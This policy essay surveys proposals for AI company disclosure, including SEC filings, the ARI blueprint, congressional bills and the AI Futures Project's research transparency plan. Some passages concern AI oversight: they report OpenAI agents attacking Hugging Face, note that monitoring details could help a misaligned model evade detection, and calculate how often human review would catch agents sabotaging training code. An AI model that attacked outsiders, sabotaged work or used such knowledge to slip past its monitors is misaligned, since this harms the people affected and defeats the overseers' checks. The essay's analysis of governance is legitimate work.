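- The SEC would keep prosecuting fraud and "AI washing", which means exaggerating what a company does with AI.
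- Congress would make it harder for large companies to stay private.

The last part mattered because OpenAI and Anthropic were both private at the time. A company used to have to register with the SEC once it had 500 shareholders of record. A 2012 law raised the limit to 2,000, or 500 who lack the wealth or income to count as accredited investors. It also stopped counting employees who received shares as pay. A fund that pools money from many investors counts as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues propose counting the people behind such funds and requiring companies to register once they have raised a certain amount privately, such as $1 billion. Anthropic has since gone public by choice, but a new 8-K item would still not apply to OpenAI.

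To find out what companies already disclose, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet each filed only around ten. Most of the 8-Ks were about deals and financial results, and safety rarely came up. An OpenAI model classified about two thirds of the filings with usable text as positive. Companies may have had more good news than bad, so this doesn't prove they were hiding bad news. Many filings were under a voluntary catch-all item, which suggests that companies were unsure where to report AI events.

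A new item would give companies a clear place to report AI incidents, but they would still decide which ones were material. Under the cyber rule, the four days start when the company concludes that an incident is material, not when it happens. The company must not unreasonably delay that decision, but it has nothing to report if it never notices the incident, as under California's rule.

### Dangers to the public that investors can ignore

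Strauss and colleagues regard materiality as a strength because investors, courts and boards already understand it, whereas technical thresholds seem arbitrary to them. It certainly avoids the problem of Claude models that fall below California's compute threshold. But most of their examples of AI incidents are commercial, such as a model that misprices loans or an outage that interrupts a service. Several disclosures about AI companies in 2026 would fit the test poorly, even if OpenAI had been a public company:

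| Disclosure | Danger to the public | Would investors need to know? |
|---|---|---|
| AI was close to doubling the speed of Anthropic's research | Less time to notice and fix problems | Yes, partly because it is good for business |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Agents can harm outsiders without being told to | Probably, once the investigations and lawsuits began |
| Contractor chats ran without Anthropic's bioweapon filters for eleven months | Someone could have got help with a weapon | Probably not, if nobody misused them |
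| OpenAI's Superalignment team got 1% or 2% of the company's computing power, not the promised 20% | Less work on controlling very capable AI | Probably not |

Investors also can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a company worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of damage, its shareholders could lose $500 billion and everyone else would bear the remaining $4.5 trillion. A risk that large would still be material, because it could wipe out the company. Companies are most likely to omit dangers that nobody could trace to one company or sue over, such as several companies gradually cutting their safety testing to keep up with each other.

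Companies can also bury a real danger among dozens of routine warnings. Listing a risk has almost no downside and may help in court, so companies have a reason to list every risk they can think of in general terms. Strauss and colleagues cite an analysis by the company Arize AI, which found that 56% of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk factor in their latest annual reports. They also cite academic research that found such warnings superficial. SEC staff have repeatedly written to companies asking for more specific information about AI.

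By one count, investors filed seven securities class actions over false or misleading statements about AI in 2023, 14 in 2024, and 12 in 2025 by autumn. This growth has been described as nearly exponential, but three numbers are weak evidence for that. These cases can punish a company for exaggerating its AI or hiding a known problem, but only investors can bring them, and only over their own losses. Someone harmed by a model who owns no shares would have to use a different law.

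## Proposed laws and standards for further disclosure

Researchers, think tanks and members of Congress have proposed that AI companies disclose public dangers whether or not investors would lose money from them. Members have introduced at least five bills on the subject since June 2026, and Congress has passed none. The proposals differ in what triggers a disclosure, what the company must disclose, who receives it, who checks it and what happens if the company does not comply.

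### Four ideas from 2024

In October 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher, made four proposals in an essay for *Time* magazine. They disagreed about much of AI policy but agreed that the public should know more about what was happening inside the companies. They proposed that:

- a company tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, as its own safety plan defines one, even if the model is still in development
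- it publish the goals and principles that it trains its models to follow
- it publish its safety cases, meaning its arguments that its models will behave safely
- the law protect employees who raise concerns.

Some of these proposals have been partly adopted. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the principles behind their models, and California protects some safety staff who report risks. The proposal that companies announce a capability when they discover it has made the least progress, although it would give the public the earliest warning. California and New York still tie most public disclosures to a model's release. Kokotajlo and Ball's proposal would also let companies set the thresholds that trigger an announcement.

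### Fifteen questions about internal models

Charnock and colleagues make a much more detailed proposal for models that do privileged work inside a company. They list 15 questions in four categories:

| Category | What the company would disclose | Main risks of disclosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the internal models relate to public ones; scores on a few benchmarks for AI research; the share of internal computing power that goes to running these models; how their abilities differ from those of public models | Rivals learn about strategy and may speed up; frequent testing is a burden |
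| Usage | Which tasks the models do; whether they run unsteered for seconds, minutes, hours or days; what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how | Rivals learn about working methods; high autonomy attracts criticism |
| Safety measures | Which safeguards exist; how the company has tried to defeat them; scores on tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor the model | Attackers learn how to get past the safeguards; poor results embarrass the company |
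| Governance | Forbidden uses; rules and reporting channels for staff; which worrying behaviours the company looks for and how it would respond; how it reviews its practices; who has access | Weak processes embarrass the company; rivals use them to excuse their own |

Publishing the computing figures could do some harm even if every company reported them honestly. Suppose a company discloses that the share of its computing power going to its internal research models has risen from 20% to 50% in three months. Its rivals might conclude that it is close to automating its research and shift their own chips to keep up. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only a rough summary, or giving the figures to regulators and investigators under a confidentiality agreement.

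For safety measures, they distinguish the methods a company uses to shape a model's behaviour from the safeguards that catch violations. A company can usually explain its training methods without helping an attacker. The details of a monitoring system are more sensitive, partly because a misaligned model could use them to avoid detection.

Confidentiality does less to address embarrassment. A regulator may still dislike what it reads, and a company that has to report everything it finds has a reason not to look thoroughly. Charnock and colleagues think that finding weaknesses early is in the companies' interest anyway. That is probably true of a bug in a monitoring system that the company can fix in a week, but it is less convincing for a practice the company wants to keep, such as letting agents change training code without review because review would slow everyone down.

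If companies will not answer all 15 questions, Charnock and colleagues would start with four: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, how the abilities of its internal and public models differ, what safeguards it has, and how much of the training process human experts review. They chose these because they thought answering them would be useful and place little burden on companies. The question about human review may be the best of the four, since the answer is a number that an investigator could check against the company's records.

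Charnock and colleagues would put the answers in a separate report instead of a system card, because much internal work does not lead to the release of any particular model. The company would issue a report whenever its use of internal models changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. A related proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy would require an update when something invalidates the company's previous safety case. Charnock and colleagues would also want the company to report new kinds of privileged work, even if it thought its previous safety case covered them.

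Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify these disclosures, but they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written report could later be used against them. California alleges a gap between the incidents OpenAI published and what it admitted privately, which gives some reason to doubt that these incentives are weak.

### Voluntary figures or compulsory filings

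The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would rely on voluntary disclosure for most figures about AI research automation. It lists five kinds of useful information:

- general measures of AI capability and what drives it, such as how much reinforcement learning contributes
- how well AI does the particular tasks involved in AI research, from debugging code to deciding which experiments to run
- what each company is automating, including how it divides its computing power and how often people review the work
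- how companies manage the risks of automation, and what has gone wrong
- the documents that describe how companies want their models to behave.

The institute wants Congress to require only the last two, along with whistleblower protections. It encourages companies to publish the rest and wants their employees to press them to do so.

The institute argues that secrecy about the general measures protects little, because most frontier companies in the United States and China probably know them already. It also thinks the public interest in each company's automation figures outweighs commercial concerns. It still advises against a legal requirement, perhaps because it wants early policies to impose little burden if the danger turns out to be small, and wants to avoid creating a regulator that somebody could misuse.

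Companies have already published some of these figures voluntarily, including Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's agent hours. But each company chose its own measure, and Anthropic let METR examine its estimates of algorithmic progress but withheld them from the public. A company is also most likely to stop publishing a figure when that figure becomes alarming.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would require companies to report the figures but keep most of them confidential. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October on the group's plan to give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI's blueprint for a federal law, sets out how such a system could work.

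The blueprint borrows from stock market regulation. Companies would report every quarter how far they had automated their research, and would report any material change within four business days of discovering it. The rules would cover any company that had trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because the filings would describe a company's research as a whole, they would avoid part of the problem with California's law, under which most duties apply only to individual models above the threshold.

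ARI wants the filings to rest on things an examiner can count. One is the share of computing power that goes to autonomous AI work in each category of research. Companies could add estimates such as how many researchers their agents are equivalent to, but only as a supplement. They would also report what fraction of the agents' output people examine, and whether their oversight passes a test with four conditions:

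- People can step in, and do, before the company uses an AI system's output in further research.
- The output arrives slowly enough for a supervisor to assess each action properly.
- The supervisor has the information and resources to check that the system is safe.
- The review procedures keep people in real control of autonomous decisions.

Government examiners would check the filings and each company's broader safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Private verifiers could join them later if enough competent ones existed. The regulator would run a fund through which companies paid these verifiers, and would cap the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from one developer. Eventually, each company would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another, making it much harder for a company to get a lenient audit by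 choosing its own verifier.

A company would face penalties for knowingly making false statements or failing to keep records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone or for correcting an honest mistake.

### The bills in Congress

The bill most directly focused on disclosure came from Senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz, both Democrats, and Katie Britt and James Lankford, both Republicans. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported on September 24 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce the bill's disclosure requirements for certain AI companies.

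In an earlier letter, published by the Office of Senator Britt, the same four senators called system cards and similar reports "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models". They wanted companies to keep monitoring models after release and to publish new developments in security and user safety. The comparison suggests that a good disclosure rule would have to standardize which tests companies report and how they run them. AI companies now choose both themselves, while food companies all list the same nutrients in the same units.

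The FTC is a natural choice to oversee disclosures aimed at customers, since it already pursues companies that deceive them. It has less obvious expertise in judging whether an unreleased model might sabotage its successor.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan were among the original backers of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as combining model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by developer size. The Institute for Progress picks out three duties in that version that cover internal models. A company would have to explain in its public framework how it reviews risks before using a model internally, and send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks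 from internal use. It would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether they involved internal use.

These duties closely resemble those in California and New York. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Trahan's revised version, from November, adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version.

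Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim et al.) compares it with the revised FRONTIER Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive because it has no binding federal safety standards.

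Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills. Its sponsors are Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, and it is the only one with a Republican backer, Maloy. The sponsors published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, with civil penalties for violations. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or external deployment. They could therefore see a dangerous model while it was still a research tool, without waiting for the company to describe it.

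The proposals compare as follows. The reporting duties listed for FRONTIER come from the July version:

| Proposal | Trigger | What the company discloses | Recipients | Who checks | If the company fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues | A significant change in internal use, or 90 days | Answers to 15 questions | The public gets summaries; regulators and investigators get details | No routine check | No penalty |
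| Institute for Progress | Incidents and risk rules by law; other figures at the company's choice | Automation figures, risk practices, incidents and intended model behaviour | Mostly the public | Outside experts can study what companies publish | No penalty for withholding automation figures |
| ARI | Every quarter, or four business days after discovering a material change | How much research AI does and how well people oversee it | The regulator; the public gets a partial summary | Government examiners, perhaps with private verifiers later | Penalties for knowing falsehoods or missing records |
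| FRONTIER Act | Regular reports; 72 hours for incidents | Risk framework, summaries of internal risk, incidents | The public and the Commerce Department | Independent verifiers | The government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | A planned release | What the regulator needs to approve the model | The new regulator | Independent verifiers | The company cannot release the model |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal or external deployment; incidents | Framework, incidents, and the model itself for testing | The government | Government evaluators inside the company | Civil penalties or a blocked release |

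Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

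Hashim thinks the company's business interests prevailed over its concern for safety. A respectable argument for requiring a court's approval is that officials could otherwise block a model to punish a company they dislike. But a company knows far more about its model than the government does, so a heavy burden of proof would make the quality of the company's disclosures especially important. Unlicensed evaluators would make those disclosures harder to trust.

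### Safety budgets and forecasts

The published descriptions of these bills do not mention any duty to report how many people or how much money or computing power a company devotes to safety research, or when it expects AI to reach a given level. Charnock and colleagues' 15 questions do not cover either subject.

ARI's blueprint comes closest to covering safety research. Companies would report the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work in each disclosure category, including one for safety, evaluation and oversight. Regulators would need to specify whether this means a share of the category's computing power or of the company's total. If safety research uses 5% of a company's computing power, and AI agents working on their own use 40% of that, the company could report 40% under the first definition or 2% under the second. Only the second figure would indicate the scale of safety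 research, and it would leave out all the work that people direct themselves.

The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish a breakdown of their computing power, and suggests dividing it into stages of training, other research and serving customers. A company could comply without revealing how much went to safety. The institute also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to write guidelines on the right balance between capability research and safety techniques. A company would have to measure that balance to follow the guidelines, but would not have to publish the result.

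The SAFE AI Act comes closest to requiring a forecast. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could make companies specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development. If a company's best model scored 160 on a capability index and the company accepted a limit of 15 points a year, the government would know that its models should not pass 175 within a year. The company might expect to gain only five points, so the limit would not be a prediction. It would still be more useful for planning than "powerful AI could emerge soon", provided the government could measure the index and the company kept within the limit.

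The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require companies to tell the government about internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research, according to a provision quoted by the Institute for Progress. Under this provision, a company would report after reaching this point and would not have to disclose beforehand when it expected to reach it.

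Congress could close most of these gaps by adding two figures to a quarterly filing like the one ARI proposes: the share of all research computing power that went to safety, under a fixed definition, and the probability that the company would cross its next danger threshold within 12 months. The filing could stay confidential, so companies would be much less tempted to use it to impress investors.

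### An imagined internal model

ARI's blueprint is detailed enough to work out what each recipient would learn. Suppose it is already law, and a covered company starts using a new model on Monday, January 11. The model exceeds the computing threshold, designs and runs experiments, and is not for sale. On Monday, March 1, the company finds that agents working on their own use 35% of the computing power for its experiments, up from 10% in December, and decides that this is a material change.

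| Recipient | What it learns | When |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The rise to 35%, and any safeguards it triggered under the company's framework | By Friday, March 5 |
| Regulator | Measures for all four categories of research, and how much of the agents' work people check | In the filing for January to March, by a date the regulator sets |
| Government examiners | How the model performs in tests and whether staff follow the framework | At scheduled examinations, or earlier after an incident or a whistleblower's report |
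| Private verifier | The company records behind the filing | Only if the regulator sends one to investigate |
| Public and rival companies | A summary of safety, evaluation and oversight | After the quarterly filing |
| Public and rival companies | Combined figures on automation across the industry | In the regulator's annual report |

The public might never see the 35% figure, because it concerns how the company runs experiments, which falls outside the category that gets a public summary. The company would publish a system card only if it released the model.

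The quarterly filing would limit how much the company gained by delaying disclosure. If the company failed to notice the change in March, or argued that it was not material, the regulator would still see the higher share in the next filing. California's incident rule does not require a later filing that would reveal an unreported incident.

The figure for human review could be the most revealing one in the filing. Imagine that the agents make 2,000 changes to the training code each day and people check a random 10% of them. If a misaligned agent sabotaged five of those changes, and the reviewers recognised sabotage whenever they saw it, their chance of catching at least one would be about

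$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^5 \approx 0.41$$

or 41%. At a review rate of 50% it would be 97%. Real reviewers miss things, so both figures are optimistic, but a regulator could see from the review rate alone that a company claiming close oversight was exaggerating.

Under Charnock and colleagues' proposal, the public would learn sooner that the model existed, although nobody could force the company to report. Starting to use the model would probably count as a significant change, which calls for a report. Even if it did not, the next report would be due within 90 days of the last one.

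### Terms that nobody can measure well

Critics of these proposals object that laws should not rely on terms such as "recursive self-improvement" while nobody can measure what they describe. The government has no established method either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a frontier developer's June blueprint that would have a stronger CAISI measure recursive self-improvement, a task that would involve as much research as enforcement.

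The objection is much stronger against limits than against disclosure. METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic's acceleration would be useful to a regulator, but one enforcing an acceleration limit of two could find the company compliant or in violation depending on the method it chose. The SAFE AI Act's power to limit the growth of capabilities would therefore need far better measures than a duty to report that growth would.

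ARI would set broad categories in law and leave the measurement rules to officials, who could revise them as the science improved. It also prefers quantities that an examiner can count. These can still mislead, since the share of computing power going to autonomous agents could rise because the agents are doing better research or because they are wasting more chips. But if every company reports the same quantity in the same way, researchers can test whether it predicts faster progress. If lawmakers waited for perfect measures before requiring disclosure, the data needed to develop those measures would stay inside the companies.

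### The cost of different state rules

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to letting states write their own AI rules because complying with many different ones is costly. The sponsors of the July version of the FRONTIER Act shared this concern and wanted uniform national standards to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations", in Ripon Advance's summary. The June blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology describes would copy state laws, including California's and New York's, into federal law and stop states from adding their own.

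The cost of disclosure looks manageable so far. California and New York impose mostly the same duties, and a company that meets New York's shorter incident-reporting deadline will usually meet California's too. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting on internal models to come at the start, when a company lists its models and sets up procedures. They did not estimate the amount, but the main state rules apply only to large companies.

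The argument gets stronger as states move beyond disclosure. Hashim and colleagues report that in November California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. A company could give two states the same report without much trouble, but it could not easily obey one state's order to shut down a model while keeping it running for everyone else.

ARI proposes a compromise in which complying with a federal rule would satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. Companies would avoid duplicate paperwork, and states could still set stricter rules. The revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR and SAFE all leave stronger state laws in place, so the main bills have moved away from Cato's position since the summer.

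### Disclosure without binding standards

Other critics say these proposals require too little. In a September 16 letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen argued that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. The coalition wanted the government to set those standards, legally required independent audits of companies, and states to remain free to go further.

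In November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own research threshold. No law then required the company to do anything differently, which supports the case for new legal requirements.

Disclosure can still change what companies do. For example, Anthropic searched its own test records after OpenAI's disclosure in July. Officials also need evidence to write good standards, and the companies hold much of it. The coalition's demands include transparent evaluations, so the disagreement is over whether Congress should wait for better information before setting binding rules.

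But binding standards can make disclosure less candid. If a company knows that reporting a failed test will stop it from releasing a model, it has a strong reason to choose an easier test. ARI tries to reduce this problem by promising that a truthful filing will never bring a penalty by itself. The promise has limits because the same filing could show that the company had broken its own safety framework. Government evaluators who run their own tests, as under the SAFE AI Act, would depend less on a company's honesty.

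Those evaluators might start work late. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Even if Congress had passed the draft in the week it appeared, most of its rules would not apply until June 2028, three months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. A reporting duty needs much less preparation than a system of government testing, so Congress could bring it into force first.

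## Proposals to open the research itself, and the case for secrecy

The bills in Congress would make companies describe parts of their research to a regulator or the public. In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, proposed what it calls total research transparency, in which companies would let everyone see the research itself. Kokotajlo said in Axios' *First look* that companies would be open about "everything but the model weights".

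The idea is part of Plan A, the group's recommendation for an arms control agreement between the United States and China. The two governments would track down existing AI chips, control the supply of new ones, and move them all to licensed data centres that the other country's auditors could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The governments would then gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, reaching superintelligence in about 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the group gives something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening.

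Both countries would use transparency to decide which kinds of research to ban. In the group's scenario, a Chinese company gets promising early results in 2031 with models that keep learning after release. Outsiders notice almost at once, and some point out that developers test a model before releasing it, so nobody would have tested what it learned afterwards. The two presidents argue and eventually agree on a ban.

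The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan includes no procedure for settling such disputes, only bargaining and threats. Kokotajlo replied that this would still be much better than the present situation. He may be right, but the objection shows that openness has limits, because two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether it is frightening.

### What outsiders could see and repeat

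Under the proposal, companies would serve customers from one set of data centres and do research in another. Customers' conversations could stay private. The research centres would sort their information into three databases:

| Database | Contents | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque | Model weights, most training data, some training settings | No human, including the company's own researchers |
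| Internal | Code, instructions to AI agents, the agents' written reasoning | People inside the secure site |
| Public | Everything that enters or leaves the site, including answers to outsiders' requests | Everyone |

Anyone could buy computing time inside a research centre, with the same access as the company's staff. Suppose a university researcher doubted a company's claim that a new training method made its model more honest. The researcher could look up the code and results, rerun the experiment on the same half-trained model, and change one setting to see whether the effect remained. Today an outsider usually has to trust the claim or try to reproduce the result on a weaker model.

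In a discussion of *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, the group concedes that the researcher still could not read most of the training data, and suggests that AI systems could inspect the data on people's behalf. One commenter there would rather have the weights than the code and data, because more existing techniques for examining a model need only the weights.

To prevent theft of the weights, the group would limit the information leaving a research centre to about one megabyte per second, auction that capacity, and publish a copy of everything sent. The speed limit alone is weak protection, because someone could send out two terabytes of weights in about 23 days. Astral Codex Ten expects theft over the network to take decades, which would require a much lower limit or far larger weights. Most of the security would therefore have to come from other people using the capacity and from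 somebody noticing weeks of suspicious traffic in the public record.

### Filtering the research, sealing it off or stopping it

The group compared total research transparency with three alternatives. The percentages are its rough guesses at how much algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders, including secret projects:

| Proposal | How informed public debate about safety would be | Progress leaked | New training |
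|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Very | 67% | Yes |
| Filtered transparency | Depends on redactions | 47% | Yes |
| Secret algorithms | Not at all | 14% | Yes |
| Halt | No new models to debate | No new large-scale research to leak | No |

Under filtered transparency, researchers would work inside a guarded site with American and Chinese auditors. The weights would go to the customer data centres, and the auditors would publish reports that both sides had approved. The researchers would also go home, and the group expects most of the secrets to get out that way. The public would depend on a small number of auditors to spot mistakes and on both governments to let them report what they found. Anthropic's redactions in METR's November assessment show how much can be removed from a report before it is published.

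Keeping algorithms secret would require much stricter rules. Researchers and auditors would have to stay on site and could not communicate with anyone outside. Even the auditors' reports would be risky, because somebody could hide pieces of the weights in them. People could still use the finished models but would have to trust the auditors completely about how companies had made them.

A halt would avoid the problem by banning large-scale AI research. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing but not see any algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes such a halt. It would also restrict research that needs few chips, since better methods would otherwise let people build dangerous models on hardware too small to monitor. A sympathetic review of the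 AI Futures Project's work, *Plan A by AI 2040*, expresses doubt that governments could slow research this much without intrusive surveillance, because the line between permitted and forbidden work would be unclear.

The leak estimates matter because a secret project could use the leaked methods to make up for a shortage of chips. In Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the think tank RAND, better algorithms make a given amount of computing power go about three times as far each year. If a share *f* of that progress leaks, then after *t* years the secret project's chips go further by a factor of

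$$G = 3^{ft}$$

After three years, that is about 9 times under total transparency, 5 times under filtered transparency and 1.6 times with secret algorithms. The real numbers should be lower, because Plan A would deliberately slow algorithmic progress. But the comparison suggests that filtering is an awkward compromise, because it would still help a secret project a great deal while the public would lose much of its ability to check the research.

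The AI Futures Project prefers total transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. *Plan A by AI 2040* supports total transparency only if governments can suppress secret projects. The group also says Plan A could work with filtered transparency, which companies and governments would accept more readily.

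### The case for openness

In April 2025, Kokotajlo had made a more general argument in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard about it. He expected companies to hide AGI for longer because their leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition or a government shutdown.

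He thought this would be unsafe because only a few dozen people would be checking whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. If the system was hiding its faults, these few people might well miss its faults. He thought it would be unethical even if the system worked as intended, because a handful of people would secretly gain enormous power over everyone else.

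Kokotajlo used to believe that openness would start a reckless race. He changed his mind because he thought the race was happening anyway and the Chinese government would find out what American companies were doing. He points out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. That comparison is less convincing for other companies, which are unlikely to spy as well as the Soviet Union did and would learn a lot from published research.

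In 2025 he recommended less than total transparency. Companies would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models used inside the company, publish their arguments that the models were safe, and let employees criticise those arguments in public. He expected this to put between 10 and 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking for problems.

*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) supports the newer proposal, partly because Cotra's team struggled to get information for METR's Frontier Risk Report. The team had to justify each question in advance by showing an obvious connection to the danger of misaligned AI. It could ask companies about risks it already suspected, but could not make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail". A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints,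 by asking whether anyone knew of any unlocked doors.

Lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the companies' answers. For months, only a very small group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. When the group could talk to other experts, those experts raised many considerations it had not thought of. The secrecy also applied inside METR. In a footnote to *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra mentions that the employee who tested Anthropic's monitoring for three weeks had to hide what he knew in meetings with his own manager.

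Full transparency would let scientists explore without knowing in advance what they were looking for, and discuss what they found with anyone from the first day. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes a related case for openness from the start, with several independent teams trying to break each result. Ordinary AI research mostly measures a system's average performance, whereas safety researchers need to know its worst behaviour, which one team can easily miss.

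Cotra also thinks rules would be easier to enforce. Many companies say they avoid putting "too much training pressure" on their models' written reasoning, because a model might learn to hide its intentions. An auditor would struggle to test such a vague promise, but researchers at rival companies could look at the training and object if the pressure seemed excessive.

Cotra does not expect to get all this. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditing, and is trying to develop one at METR.

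### The case for secrecy

Stealing a training method can help a rival more than stealing a model, because the method can improve every model the rival makes afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that leaks could give away advantages that took years and billions of dollars to build. They point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly matched leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing power, partly through better algorithms. A hostile state that could not buy enough advanced chips would benefit most from methods that need fewer of them.

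Publication also helps careless developers. A company with a six-month lead can use some of that time to test its model and fix the problems it finds. If it has to publish every advance immediately, its lead shrinks and the least cautious competitor can determine how fast the others move. Some methods are cheap enough for a small team to apply to models that anyone can download. Nobody can withdraw those models or methods once they are public. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* worries that new techniques could make even existing downloadable models dangerous.

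Opening the research would also help attackers. Someone who can read the code for a bioweapon filter can test ways around it in private before trying one on the real system. The AI Futures Project would keep a small amount of sensitive information secret, but officials would have to identify that information correctly in advance.

The group acknowledges that full openness, like narrower reporting duties, might discourage companies from studying their models' misbehaviour. Companies might be more willing to look for problems if they had to disclose them only to auditors.

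The arguments for secrecy are serious, and the ones about training methods seem strongest. But research is hard to keep secret from the states that worry people most. In the RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who rated human spying as highly feasible for adversaries at every level of skill. Some of the most valuable ideas are simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call. Stopping the most capable adversaries could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel. A company that takes only ordinary precautions may therefore keep its methods from the public and academic researchers but not from a foreign intelligence service.

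### Separating safety findings from capability findings

Much of this disagreement would disappear if companies could publish what they learn about safety and keep everything else secret. Sometimes they can, as when Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had not run on contractors' chats. Other companies learned that they should check their own contractors' accounts, without learning anything about how to build a better model.

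Safety and capabilities research are much harder to separate in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences. A developer who explains how to use it to make a model refuse dangerous requests also explains how to make a model much better at following instructions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think anyone who had obtained the method before publication would have gained an advantage that compounded with every new model.

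Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025) conclude that rivals may be able to work together on shared protocols and on methods of verifying what others are doing with AI. They are more cautious about tests of whether models can help make weapons, because these can reveal sensitive information about the weapons even if they don't improve anyone's AI.

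*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for safety projects whose results had a sufficiently low correlation with general capabilities. Companies could use a similar test to decide what to publish, but it would work better for established methods than for new ones. When researchers described reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, for example, they had no modern chatbots on which to measure how much it would improve capabilities.

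Whether a finding is safe to publish can also depend on what it is. METR asked companies whether their models could reason in "neuralese", an internal code that people cannot read, instead of in English. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all said they did not use such designs. That answer reassures the public and reveals little that rivals could use. A company that answered yes would be disclosing a much more important safety problem, but it might also be telling its rivals that the design works, which would give it a better excuse for staying silent.

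### The comparison with nuclear inspections

The United States and the Soviet Union found ways to share some information about nuclear weapons while keeping the rest secret. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised detonation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the devices were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country measured the size of a nuclear explosion at the other's test site without learning how the bomb worked.

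Inspectors could similarly count AI chips and check how many were training models, which is most of what they would need to enforce a halt. The comparison is less useful for a plan that allows research to continue, because inspectors have to see a training method to judge whether it is safe, and once they have seen it they know how to use it.

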